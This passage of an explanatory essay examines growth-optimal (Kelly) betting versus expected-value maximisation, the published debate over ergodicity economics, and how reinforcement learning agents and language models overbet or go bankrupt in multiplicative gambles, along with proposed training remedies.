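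A player can choose to care about typical results, for example by maximising median wealth, which in a long game leads to the Kelly stake. Demski points out that this departs from Bayesian decision theory, which weighs every possible result by its probability. It also works badly as a general rule, because someone who looks only at the median ignores a 49% chance of disaster. Judging options by their worst 2% of results helps with that case, but if a 10% chance of the worst possible result is unavoidable, every option looks equally bad.

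Demski is still somewhat attracted to ignoring extremely unlikely prizes, partly because this blocks puzzles such as Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. But Demski knows of no sound general principle that would justify it.

Many favourable bets don't gradually push everyone towards logarithmic behaviour. The economist Jan Mossin showed that investors with certain utility functions, including Tom's, can treat each round as if it were the last, so they never move towards the Kelly stake. This counts against Demski's expectation that a long series of bets would make most cautious investors act like Kelly bettors. A bet can still change how much money is worth. If a traveller needs 5 dollars for a bus and has 2.50, an even double-or-nothing bet gives that 2.50 a value it wouldn't otherwise have.

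Demski does accept one argument that doesn't depend on logarithmic utility: any other strategy beats Kelly's at most half the time. In the coin game, this is true of rivals who always stake some other fixed fraction, but not of rivals who can change their stake. Suppose a rival stakes 0.27 on the first toss. Heads puts them 0.9% ahead of the Kelly player, and they can keep that lead by copying the Kelly stake afterwards. Tails puts them 0.9% behind, and they then stake 0.3 on the second toss, which puts them 1.3% ahead if it lands heads. After two tosses, the rival is ahead in three cases out of four and 3.1% behind in the other. Someone who cares only about being richer than the Kelly player therefore has a reason to depart from the Kelly stake.

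SimonM and Demski end up with similar views. SimonM admits he has no clear idea of his utility function, but he wants to be able to repeat his actions without risking ruin. Demski agrees that this is a good way to argue for the Kelly stake. People find the Kelly player's behaviour sensible and the expected-money maximiser's absurd, which suggests that their utility is closer to logarithmic in money than linear.

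### Comparing gambles that grow in different ways

The growth rule has trouble when a person must choose between additive and multiplicative gambles. An additive bet that wins 50 or loses 40 gains an average of 5 units a round, while the Kelly stake in the multiplicative coin game gains 0.62% a round. These rates are in different units, so they can't be compared directly.

One way to compare them is by typical wealth at a particular date. For someone who starts with 100, the fixed bet leads for about the first 535 rounds, then the Kelly stake overtakes it. Without an end date, any steady percentage growth eventually beats any fixed gain, so the rule would rank growth of 0.62% a round above a gain of even 5 million units a round. With an end date, the comparison depends on how long the person intends to play and why they care about typical wealth on that date. An expected-utility maximiser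 with the same end date can compare the two gambles directly by their final results.

Some mixed gambles still have a well-defined long-run growth rate. Suppose heads doubles a player's wealth and tails costs one unit. The average change in the logarithm of wealth depends on current wealth, but it approaches ½ ln 2, or about 0.347 a round, as the player gets richer and losing one unit matters less. It is 0.342 at a wealth of 100 and almost exactly 0.347 at 10,000. A player who avoids early ruin therefore has a long-run growth rate of ½ ln 2 a round.

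*Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) describes a harder case, in which the size of a payment is certain but its date is not. Suppose a payment of 100 arrives after either one month or three, with equal probability, and a new wait of the same kind begins after each payment. The average wait is two months, so in the long run the person receives 50 a month. But the rates for the two waits are 100 and 33.3 a month, which average 66.7. Changing the scale on which we measure the payment can't remove this difference, because the uncertainty is in the time we divide by. The paper concludes that no ergodic growth rate exists for such lotteries. Peters and Adamou rewrite the long-run rate in the coin game as the expected value of an ergodic quantity. That isn't possible here, though the person can still use the long-run rate directly.

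Demski's broader objection is that Peters has to choose both a quantity to average over time and a way of turning a single decision into an endlessly repeated game. The second choice is easy for bets like the coin game, but much less clear for the decisions of a whole life, where each decision happens once and the series ends when the person dies.

### The critics and the published reply

Doctor and colleagues question whether growth is a sensible goal over a short period. They imagine someone with 10,000 dollars choosing between two processes. The first reduces the money to half a cent after three rounds. The second has a 99.9% chance of ending with 10 million dollars and a 0.1% chance of ending with nothing. They argue that the growth rule favours the first.

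This happens because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which outweighs any gain. If the unlucky 0.1% kept a single cent, the average change in the logarithm would be about +6.9, and the rule would strongly favour the second process. The example therefore counts against any rule that treats having no money as infinitely bad, including logarithmic utility. An expected-utility theorist can respond by choosing a different utility function, but someone who derives the logarithm from the gamble cannot.

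In *The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Ford and Kay (2023) describe ergodicity economics as traditional growth optimisation with "a new metaphysical justification". They argue that any general theory of choice under uncertainty needs psychology, which Peters's justification tries to leave out. They also claim that growth-optimal approaches are always incompatible with expected utility theory.

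This is consistent with the match between the two theories that Peters and Adamou describe, because that match holds for only one kind of gamble at a time. In expected utility theory, the utility function depends on the person, whereas under the growth rule it changes with the gamble. The two theories can therefore be different even if they give the same result for every stake in the coin game.

Eleven researchers, including Peters, responded in Hulme, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues (2023), *Reply to "The Limitations of Growth-Optimal Approaches to Decision Making Under Uncertainty"*. They said Ford and Kay believe that the theory works only where there is no measurable uncertainty, which would make its results trivial. The eleven answered that uncertainty is large in the situations their model covers, and that laboratory experiments have found differences between its predictions and those of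 expected utility theory. Ford and Kay replied that the eleven had misread their paper and had not answered their criticism.

People can disagree about how uncertain the coin game is if one cares about the growth rate and another about how much they can spend. After 1,000 tosses at the Kelly stake, the growth rate achieved is typically within 0.35 percentage points of its long-run value of 0.62% a round, so the first person faces little remaining risk. The second faces a great deal, because median wealth is about 50,000 but a typical deviation in luck multiplies or divides it by 34, giving a range from roughly 1,500 to 1.7 million.

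### What the experiments can show

The growth rule predicts that people will take more risk when gains and losses are fixed amounts than when they are percentages of wealth. If people instead apply one unchanging utility function to each gamble separately, their attitude to risk should be the same in both settings.

Meder and colleagues tested this in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019). People chose between gambles that added to or subtracted from their wealth, and between gambles that multiplied it. The researchers then estimated the utility function that best fitted the choices in each setting. People were more averse to risk when gambles were multiplicative. The estimated utility functions were roughly linear in the additive setting and roughly logarithmic in the multiplicative one, close to those that maximise long-run growth in each.

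Doctor and colleagues object that the two settings also differed in how clear the probabilities were and how hard they were to calculate, which could have affected how cautious people were. They also object that the analysis applied a static version of expected utility theory to a task in which wealth changed over time. Someone with a fixed utility function over final wealth can also accept a toss in an additive setting and refuse it in a multiplicative one, as the example with the added 400 and the fivefold multiplication shows. To decide between the theories, an experiment would have to compare the growth rule with a version of expected utility theory that takes later rounds into account.

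The result is still a problem for the simple theory that people judge every gamble separately with the same utility function. It also suggests that people can respond to whether gains and losses add or multiply. But it can't show that they ought to maximise growth, because people can share a habit that doesn't serve their goals. *Are economists getting choice theory all wrong because of ergodicity?* argues that Peters mixes the claim that people do maximise growth with the claim that they should.

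People also don't bet well in every multiplicative game, as the erratic stakes in Haghani and Dewey's experiment showed.

### Bets on many lives

Some effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, have applied the argument to choices that affect everyone. They imagine a button that has a 90% chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10% chance of ending the world. Each press raises expected happiness by 80%. After 200 presses, expected happiness is about 10⁵¹ times its original level, but the chance that the world still exists is about 7 in 10 billion.

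Supporters of the growth rule say this is a reason to reject expected value for repeated, multiplicative risks but keep it for one-off choices and additive benefits. An altruist could then count every life equally when funding ordinary health programmes and still refuse to keep pressing the button.

Critics reply that the example only shows what it means to value happiness linearly. Someone who does should accept the near-certain end of the world in return for an enormous gain in the few histories where the world survives. Someone who finds this unacceptable can value each extra unit of happiness less than the last. Suppose, for example, that utility is the square root of happiness, and that pressing a button has a 51% chance of doubling happiness and a 49% chance of ending the world. Pressing it even once is then a bad choice, because the expected utility is 0.51 × √2 ≈ 0.72, compared with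 1 for leaving it alone. Uncomfortably for an altruist, saving one more life may then count for less in a world that is already doing well. The critics argue that this is true of any rule that makes the choice depend on how much there is to lose.

Ford, who wrote the critique with Kay, objects to using one theory for some choices and an incompatible theory for others. The boundary between the two kinds of choice is also unclear, because anyone can describe a finite series of bets as a single bet. For instance, two tosses of the coin game are one gamble with three possible results.

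Ford finds the special treatment of ruin equally hard to apply. A gambler who runs out of cash for the night is ruined in that game, but it seems odd to need a different theory of choice just because the casino won't accept a credit card. And if any chance of final ruin overrode every other consideration, people would have to put preventing a catastrophic asteroid strike ahead of everything else, however unlikely the strike was.

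## What happens when learning systems are trained on expected return

A reinforcement learning program runs its current policy many times, adds up the rewards in each run and shifts the policy towards the actions that led to high totals. Because it averages over these runs, it raises an estimate of the expected return.

A perfect maximiser of expected return would stake everything in the coin game. A real program, however, can only estimate the expected return from a limited number of runs, and the runs that make the average high are rare. It might therefore never learn that large stakes have the higher average.

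### A standard algorithm in the coin game

Baumann and colleagues (2023; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025) tested this with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that changes its policy a little at a time. They used the default settings. PPO chose the stake before each toss and received the change in wealth as its reward. After 100,000 training episodes, they ran the policy 100 times, each for 1,000 tosses with a starting wealth of 100.

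The median final wealth under PPO was 0.00025 and the mean was 115. When PPO was trained again with the change in the logarithm of wealth as its reward, the median rose to 5,645 and the mean to 15,883.

The first agent bet too much, but it did not stake everything each time. Doing so would have given a median of about 10⁻²¹. Baumann and colleagues (2026) likewise describe the policies PPO learned as less harmful than always staking everything, although wealth still shrinks under them.

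The second agent seems to have been too cautious. Its results are close to those of a player who always stakes a tenth of their wealth, which gives a median wealth of about 5,400 and an expected wealth of about 14,700 after 1,000 tosses. The Kelly stake of a quarter would give a median of about 50,000.

Each pair of figures comes from one trained policy, so the 100 runs show variation from the coin flips but not between training runs. Baumann and colleagues say that the figures vary between training runs, but that the logarithmic reward consistently gives better results. An agent trained on it sometimes gets stuck at a stake of zero, which at least preserves the original 100.

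### Why 100 runs hide the mean

The agent trained to raise the average had a mean of only 115 over 100 runs, compared with 15,883 for the agent trained on logarithms. When Baumann and colleagues ran the first agent's policy a million times, its mean rose to about 48,010, which is higher than the other agent's.

They explain that a few of the 100,000 training episodes bring enormous winnings, from which PPO learns to value risky stakes highly. A test of 100 runs will probably contain no such win.

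Even the average of a million runs can fall far short of the expected value. A player who always stakes 69% of their wealth has the same median as the first agent, 0.00025, but an expected wealth of about 4 × 10¹⁶. The average of a million such players would typically be in the tens of billions, because a million runs are unlikely to include the luckiest paths. That is still far above 48,010, so the first agent's stakes must have varied from round to round.

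### Learning a transformation from data

The logarithm works in the coin game because the designer knows that gains and losses are percentages of wealth. A program usually has to discover how its rewards behave. Baumann and colleagues therefore developed a method that learns a suitable transformation from a record of past returns. The program still maximises an expected value, but of the change in transformed wealth. The method has four steps:

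1. Run a policy and record total wealth after every round.
2. For each round, pair the wealth before it with the logarithm of the squared change in wealth, and fit a smooth curve through these points. The curve estimates how large the changes usually are at each level of wealth.
3. Build a transformation h whose slope at each level of wealth is one divided by the typical size of a change there.
4. Train the program on the changes in h.

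The third step rescales changes so that a typical change is about the same size everywhere.

The coin game shows how this leads to the logarithm. From wealth u, a full stake brings a change of +0.5u or −0.4u, and the average squared change is

(0.25 + 0.16)/2 × u² = 0.205u².

The typical change is the square root of this, about 0.45u. The slope of h is 1/(0.45u), so h is about 2.2 times the logarithm of wealth. In the version with fixed bets, a typical change is about 45 units at every level of wealth, so h is a straight line and the program maximises expected money as usual.

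Baumann and colleagues recorded one game at full stake, learned the transformation from it and used it to train PPO. Over 100 runs, the median was about 17,517 and the mean about 956,884. The median is higher than with the exact logarithm, but this probably reflects differences between training runs, since no transformation should suit this game better than the logarithm.

One recording is enough here because the transformation has the same shape at every stake. In other tasks, changing the policy may alter how rewards behave. Baumann and colleagues therefore built the method into REINFORCE, an older algorithm that updates the policy only after an episode ends. Their version fits a new transformation after every episode, then updates the policy using the average change in transformed returns.

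A program that refitted the transformation for each stake without fixing its scale would learn to bet almost nothing. In the coin game, a player who stakes a fraction F of their wealth has typical changes of 0.45F times current wealth, so the transformation fitted to that player's own record is the logarithm divided by 0.45F. The average change in transformed wealth is the growth rate divided by the same number. This average rises as the stake shrinks, from about 0.055 at the Kelly stake to 0.088 at a stake of 0.1 and 0.108 at a stake of 0.01. Baumann and colleagues avoid this problem in the coin game by fitting the transformation only once.

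They tested the new version of REINFORCE on two standard simulated tasks. In both, they changed the machine after training to see whether the policy still worked.

- **Cart-pole:** the program moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It trained for episodes of 100 steps, then had to balance a pole of twice the length for 200 steps. The new version came closer to the maximum return of 200 than ordinary REINFORCE, but the difference was small.
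- **Reacher:** the program moves a jointed arm to a target. After training, one section of the arm grew from a length of 1 to 1.5. The new version could still do the task, while the ordinary one ended up close to the lowest possible reward.

These results are averages over five runs, and they concern robustness to a changed machine rather than overbetting. Baumann and colleagues connect the two through earlier work that relates robustness against heavy-tailed outcomes to robustness against model errors. But in cart-pole, the policy with the highest expected return keeps the pole up, which is also best for a single path, so a better score there doesn't show that the ordinary objective was wrong.

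The transformation may also help by making training easier. Baumann and colleagues point out that it makes returns grow roughly in a straight line, which a learning algorithm should handle more easily. The program could then do better even if its goal has hardly changed.

The method needs a complete record of returns before it can fit the transformation, so it does not yet work with algorithms that learn after every step. The transformation also depends only on the total return so far, although the size of future rewards may depend on where the agent is and what it does. Making the typical size of changes equal only approximates making rewards ergodic, because the average change can still depend on wealth.

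### Adding the growth rate to the objective

Sheng and Baumann (2025), in *Beyond expected value*, leave the rewards as they are and add a second term to the objective. Their program maximises

(1 − λ) × expected return + λ × growth rate,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. At λ = 0 this is ordinary reinforcement learning, and at λ = 1 only growth counts.

The program has to estimate the growth rate from the rewards it collects. If each step multiplies wealth by some factor, the natural estimate is the geometric mean of those factors. But rewards in general can be zero or negative, and then the geometric mean may not exist.

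Sheng and Baumann modify it by adding up the rewards over a window of N steps, taking the Nth root of the sum's absolute value and restoring the sign. With a window of two steps, a sum of 9 becomes 3 and a sum of −9 becomes −3.

In two tosses of the coin game at full stake, starting from 100, the four possible changes in wealth are +125, −10, −10 and −64. The average change is positive, but the modified values are about +11.2, −3.2, −3.2 and −8, which average −0.79.

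| Stake | Average change in wealth over two tosses | Average of the modified geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 2.52 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 5.06 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 10.25 | −0.79 |

The modified mean, shown in the last column, correctly penalises overbetting, but it is highest at a stake of about a third, slightly above the Kelly stake. The root reduces large wins more than small ones, much as a logarithm does.

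The full algorithm is a form of Q-learning, in which a program keeps an estimate of the long-term value of each action in each state. It repeats the following steps:

1. Follow the current policy for N steps and record the rewards.
2. Compute both the usual discounted sum of these rewards and their modified geometric mean.
3. Combine the two with the weights 1 − λ and λ, and use the result to update the value of the first action.
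4. Choose the action with the highest value from then on.

Sheng and Baumann compared the algorithm with ordinary Q-learning over the same number of steps. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the algorithm used windows of two steps and did better than Q-learning at every value of λ above zero. In cart-pole, it used windows of five steps and did better at most values. Both the median and the mean return improved over 100 episodes. Baumann and colleagues (2026) also report that the algorithm learns a winning strategy in the coin game at λ = 1.

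The program with the extra term achieved a higher average return than ordinary Q-learning, even though average return is what ordinary Q-learning tries to maximise. Ordinary Q-learning must therefore have fallen short of its own goal in these tasks, so maximising the wrong quantity was not its only problem. The extra term may have helped the program learn.

The method also works only with a finite list of actions, so the agent cannot freely choose its stake, and the designer has to tune both λ and N. The two terms scale differently with the units of reward. With a window of two steps, multiplying every reward by 100 multiplies the expected return by 100 but the modified mean by only 10, so the same λ puts less weight on growth.

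The theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out traps. It also assumes that some transformation would make the rewards ergodic, although the program does not need that transformation as an input.

### Training over repeated rounds

A third approach changes only the training episode and leaves the reward and the objective as they are. The agent faces the same gamble several times in a row and carries its wealth from one round to the next. Verbruggen, Vanhoyweghen and Ginis apply this approach to neural networks in *Model-Agnostic Solutions for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-Ergodic Contexts* (2026). They had earlier used it with simpler programs that store the value of each action in a table.

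In their first experiment, the agent chooses between a safe action that multiplies its wealth by 1.2 and a risky one that doubles or halves it. Let p be the chance that the risky action halves it. The two actions have the same expected value when

0.5p + 2(1 − p) = 1.2,

which gives p ≈ 0.53. They have the same growth rate when

p ln 0.5 + (1 − p) ln 2 = ln 1.2,

which gives p ≈ 0.37. Between these two values, an agent that maximises expected wealth takes the risk and one that maximises growth plays safe. The value of p at which a trained agent switches to the safe action therefore reveals which of the two it has learned.

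Verbruggen and colleagues trained 40 agents for each value of p, with 10,000 episodes per agent. Agents that trained on single rounds switched close to 0.53, as an expected-value maximiser would. As the number of rounds per episode increased, the switching point moved towards 0.37.

The second experiment lets the agent choose a stake. A win triples the amount staked, a loss leaves a fifth of it, and the rest of the agent's wealth stays the same. The training procedure is short:

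1. The agent starts with 10 units and chooses a fraction to stake.
2. The program applies this fraction for M rounds.
3. The agent receives its final wealth minus its starting wealth as the reward.
4. The program updates the policy.

A maximiser of expected wealth stakes everything as soon as the chance of winning exceeds about 29%. The Kelly stake is zero at that point and rises steadily, reaching 37.5% when the chance of winning is 50% and 100% when it is about 86%. The researchers trained 20 agents per setting for 100,000 episodes each, with the number of rounds, M, set to 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20. The agents learned to stake close to all or nothing when there was one round, and their stakes moved close to Kelly's when there were more.

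This is surprising, because the expected reward still favours staking everything. At even odds over 20 rounds, the two policies compare as follows.

| Stake | Expected final wealth | Median final wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | 579 | 76 |
| 1 | About 120,900 | 0.06 |

An agent that truly maximised its expected reward would choose the second row. Verbruggen and colleagues attribute the result to typical outcomes dominating what the agent experiences. This explanation fits the numbers for long episodes. About 64% of the expected wealth at full stake comes from players who win at least 19 of the 20 rounds, and only one player in 50,000 does so. An agent that staked everything in all 100,000 episodes would see about two such episodes.

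Rare wins can't be the whole explanation, because the agents' behaviour changes even with only a few rounds. A player who stakes everything for two rounds at even odds wins both a quarter of the time, so such wins should appear often in training.

Another possible cause is how the network in the first experiment learns from its errors. Many programs minimise the squared error of their value estimates, which pulls the estimates towards the mean outcome. This network squares only small errors and counts large ones in proportion to their size, which pulls its estimates towards the median. As wealth compounds over more rounds, more of the errors are large. Verbruggen and colleagues did not compare ways of measuring errors, so it is unclear how much this contributes.

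Either way, the remedy works because the agent fails to maximise its stated objective. An agent that learned more accurately, or from many more episodes, might return to staking everything. The other two remedies don't have this weakness, because they change the objective.

Baumann and colleagues (2026) report that training over repeated rounds also beats standard training in the coin game. They expect such training to be difficult in complex environments, where the agent would have to learn how the states change over time. Verbruggen and colleagues found it much harder to train a single agent for all odds than separate agents for fixed odds. The single agent needed more episodes and longer games before its policy settled.

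### Why maximising average reward does not help

Some reinforcement learning programs maximise the average reward per step over an endless run. They first take the expected total over all paths, then divide by the number of steps and let that number grow, so the result can differ from the time average of a single path. Baumann and colleagues point out that taking the expectation first makes no difference if rewards are ergodic, but it does in the coin game.

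For a player who stakes everything, the expected gain per round keeps growing with the number of rounds, from about 6.3 over 10 rounds to 130.5 over 100. At the Kelly stake, it is only about 2.5 over 100 rounds. A program that maximises average reward therefore still chooses the full stake. If the program followed a single path instead, its average gain per round from staking everything would tend to zero.

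Reversing the order would still not identify the Kelly stake. At any fixed stake between 0 and 0.5, wealth grows exponentially along almost every path, so the average gain in money per round increases without limit. Every such stake then has the same infinite score, and the program needs a measure such as the logarithm to distinguish them.

Maximising average reward solves the delivery robot's problem. In an endless run, the expected reward per trip tends to zero on the direct route but stays at 80 points on the safe one, so a program that doesn't discount future rewards chooses the safe route.

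### Risk-sensitive learning

Researchers who want cautious agents often apply an exponential transformation to the return before they maximise its expected value. In the version that Baumann and colleagues tested, the transformed return is

h(R) = β exp(βR),

where R is the total return. A negative β makes the agent averse to risk and a positive one makes it seek risk.

In the coin game, the risk-averse agents consistently learned to stake nothing. They kept their 100 units, a better result than ordinary PPO's near-total loss, but had no growth. With a positive β, the calculation quickly produced numbers too large for the computer. At β = 1, a wealth of 710 is enough to exceed the range of double-precision arithmetic.

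A short calculation helps explain the zero stakes. For a single toss and a negative β, the best stake is about 0.25/|β| units, whatever the player's wealth. If β is −0.01, this is about 25 units, which is the Kelly stake for someone with 100 units but only 0.25% of the wealth of someone with 10,000. If β is −1, the best stake is only a quarter of a unit, even at the start. Steady growth in this game requires the stake to rise with wealth, but this rule keeps it fixed.

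Baumann and colleagues derive the same mismatch from the way returns grow. They show that the exponential transformation makes rewards ergodic when returns grow logarithmically, quickly at first and then more and more slowly. Their example is a robot arm that gets close to a target with one rapid movement, then needs many small corrections. Wealth in the coin game follows the opposite pattern, because each gain makes the next one larger.

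### How far this evidence goes

The coin-game experiment shows that a widely used algorithm can learn to overbet from experience, without being given the formula for expected wealth. It adds little to the case that overbetting is harmful, because that follows from arithmetic. It also doesn't show how often the problem arises in tasks that people care about.

All three remedies work in the coin game, but Baumann and colleagues (2026) present them as starting points and note that researchers have applied them only to fairly simple environments. The benchmark results come from different algorithms, reward settings and tests, so they don't show which remedy is best.

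Nobody can yet say how non-ergodic a typical reinforcement learning task is. Physicists have measures of how far a process departs from ergodicity, but Baumann and colleagues (2026) list a principled empirical measure for reinforcement learning as an open problem. Without one, it is hard to tell whether a remedy improved a score because it closed the gap between the expected return and the time average, or because it made learning easier. An experiment could separate these explanations by varying that gap while keeping the rest of the task the same.

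### Language models and deployed agents

The experiments with PPO and the three remedies all used simulations in which small programs learned a single task. No published study appears to have trained a large language model on expected return in a favourable, multiplicative gamble and checked whether it learns to overbet, or to have traced such a failure in a deployed agent. The two nearest studies let existing language models gamble, but the models mostly faced bad bets in both.

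*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gave five language models a sum of money to bet on the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League. The models could analyse past matches, write prediction programs and choose their stakes, and the benchmark scored them on the change in the logarithm of their wealth. Each model played the season five times. Every model lost money on average, from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 89.6% for Kimi K2.5, and six of the 25 attempts ended with no money left.

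Poor staking contributed to these losses. Nearly every model discussed the Kelly stake in its reasoning, but in nine attempts the model bet without using a principled method to set its stakes. In seven, the model wrote code for the Kelly stake but never ran it. Kimi K2.5 ended one attempt by accidentally betting 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

Grady and colleagues conclude that the models lost money mainly because they predicted poorly. The models' forecasts were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, which also included a margin of about 5.3%. Even without a margin, a Kelly bettor's money grows only if the bettor's probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's. An agent facing an unfavourable bet should stake as little as possible whether it is maximising expected money or growth, so we can't conclude from the losses that the models pursued the wrong goal. Grady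 and colleagues also tested the models as they were, without training them on expected return in this game.

Lee, Shin and colleagues tested six language models on a simulated slot machine in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025). Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, for an average loss of 10%. The models started with $100 and could stop at any time. With bets fixed at $10, between 0% and 3.1% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could choose any stake from $5 to $100, the range was 5% to 72%.

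One of the models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, but in 85% when it could choose again every round. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the chance to raise the stake after a loss, though they note that the model often placed no bet when its stake was fixed.

In this game, a maximiser of expected money would stop immediately. Explicitly instructing the models to maximise expected value reduced the extra bankruptcies that occurred when they could choose their stakes. The models were ruined because they departed from maximising expected value, whereas a coin player who stakes everything is ruined by following it.

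A direct test would need favourable gambles like the coin game. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* compared people's choices in additive and multiplicative gambles, and researchers could do the same with a language model before and after training it on expected return.
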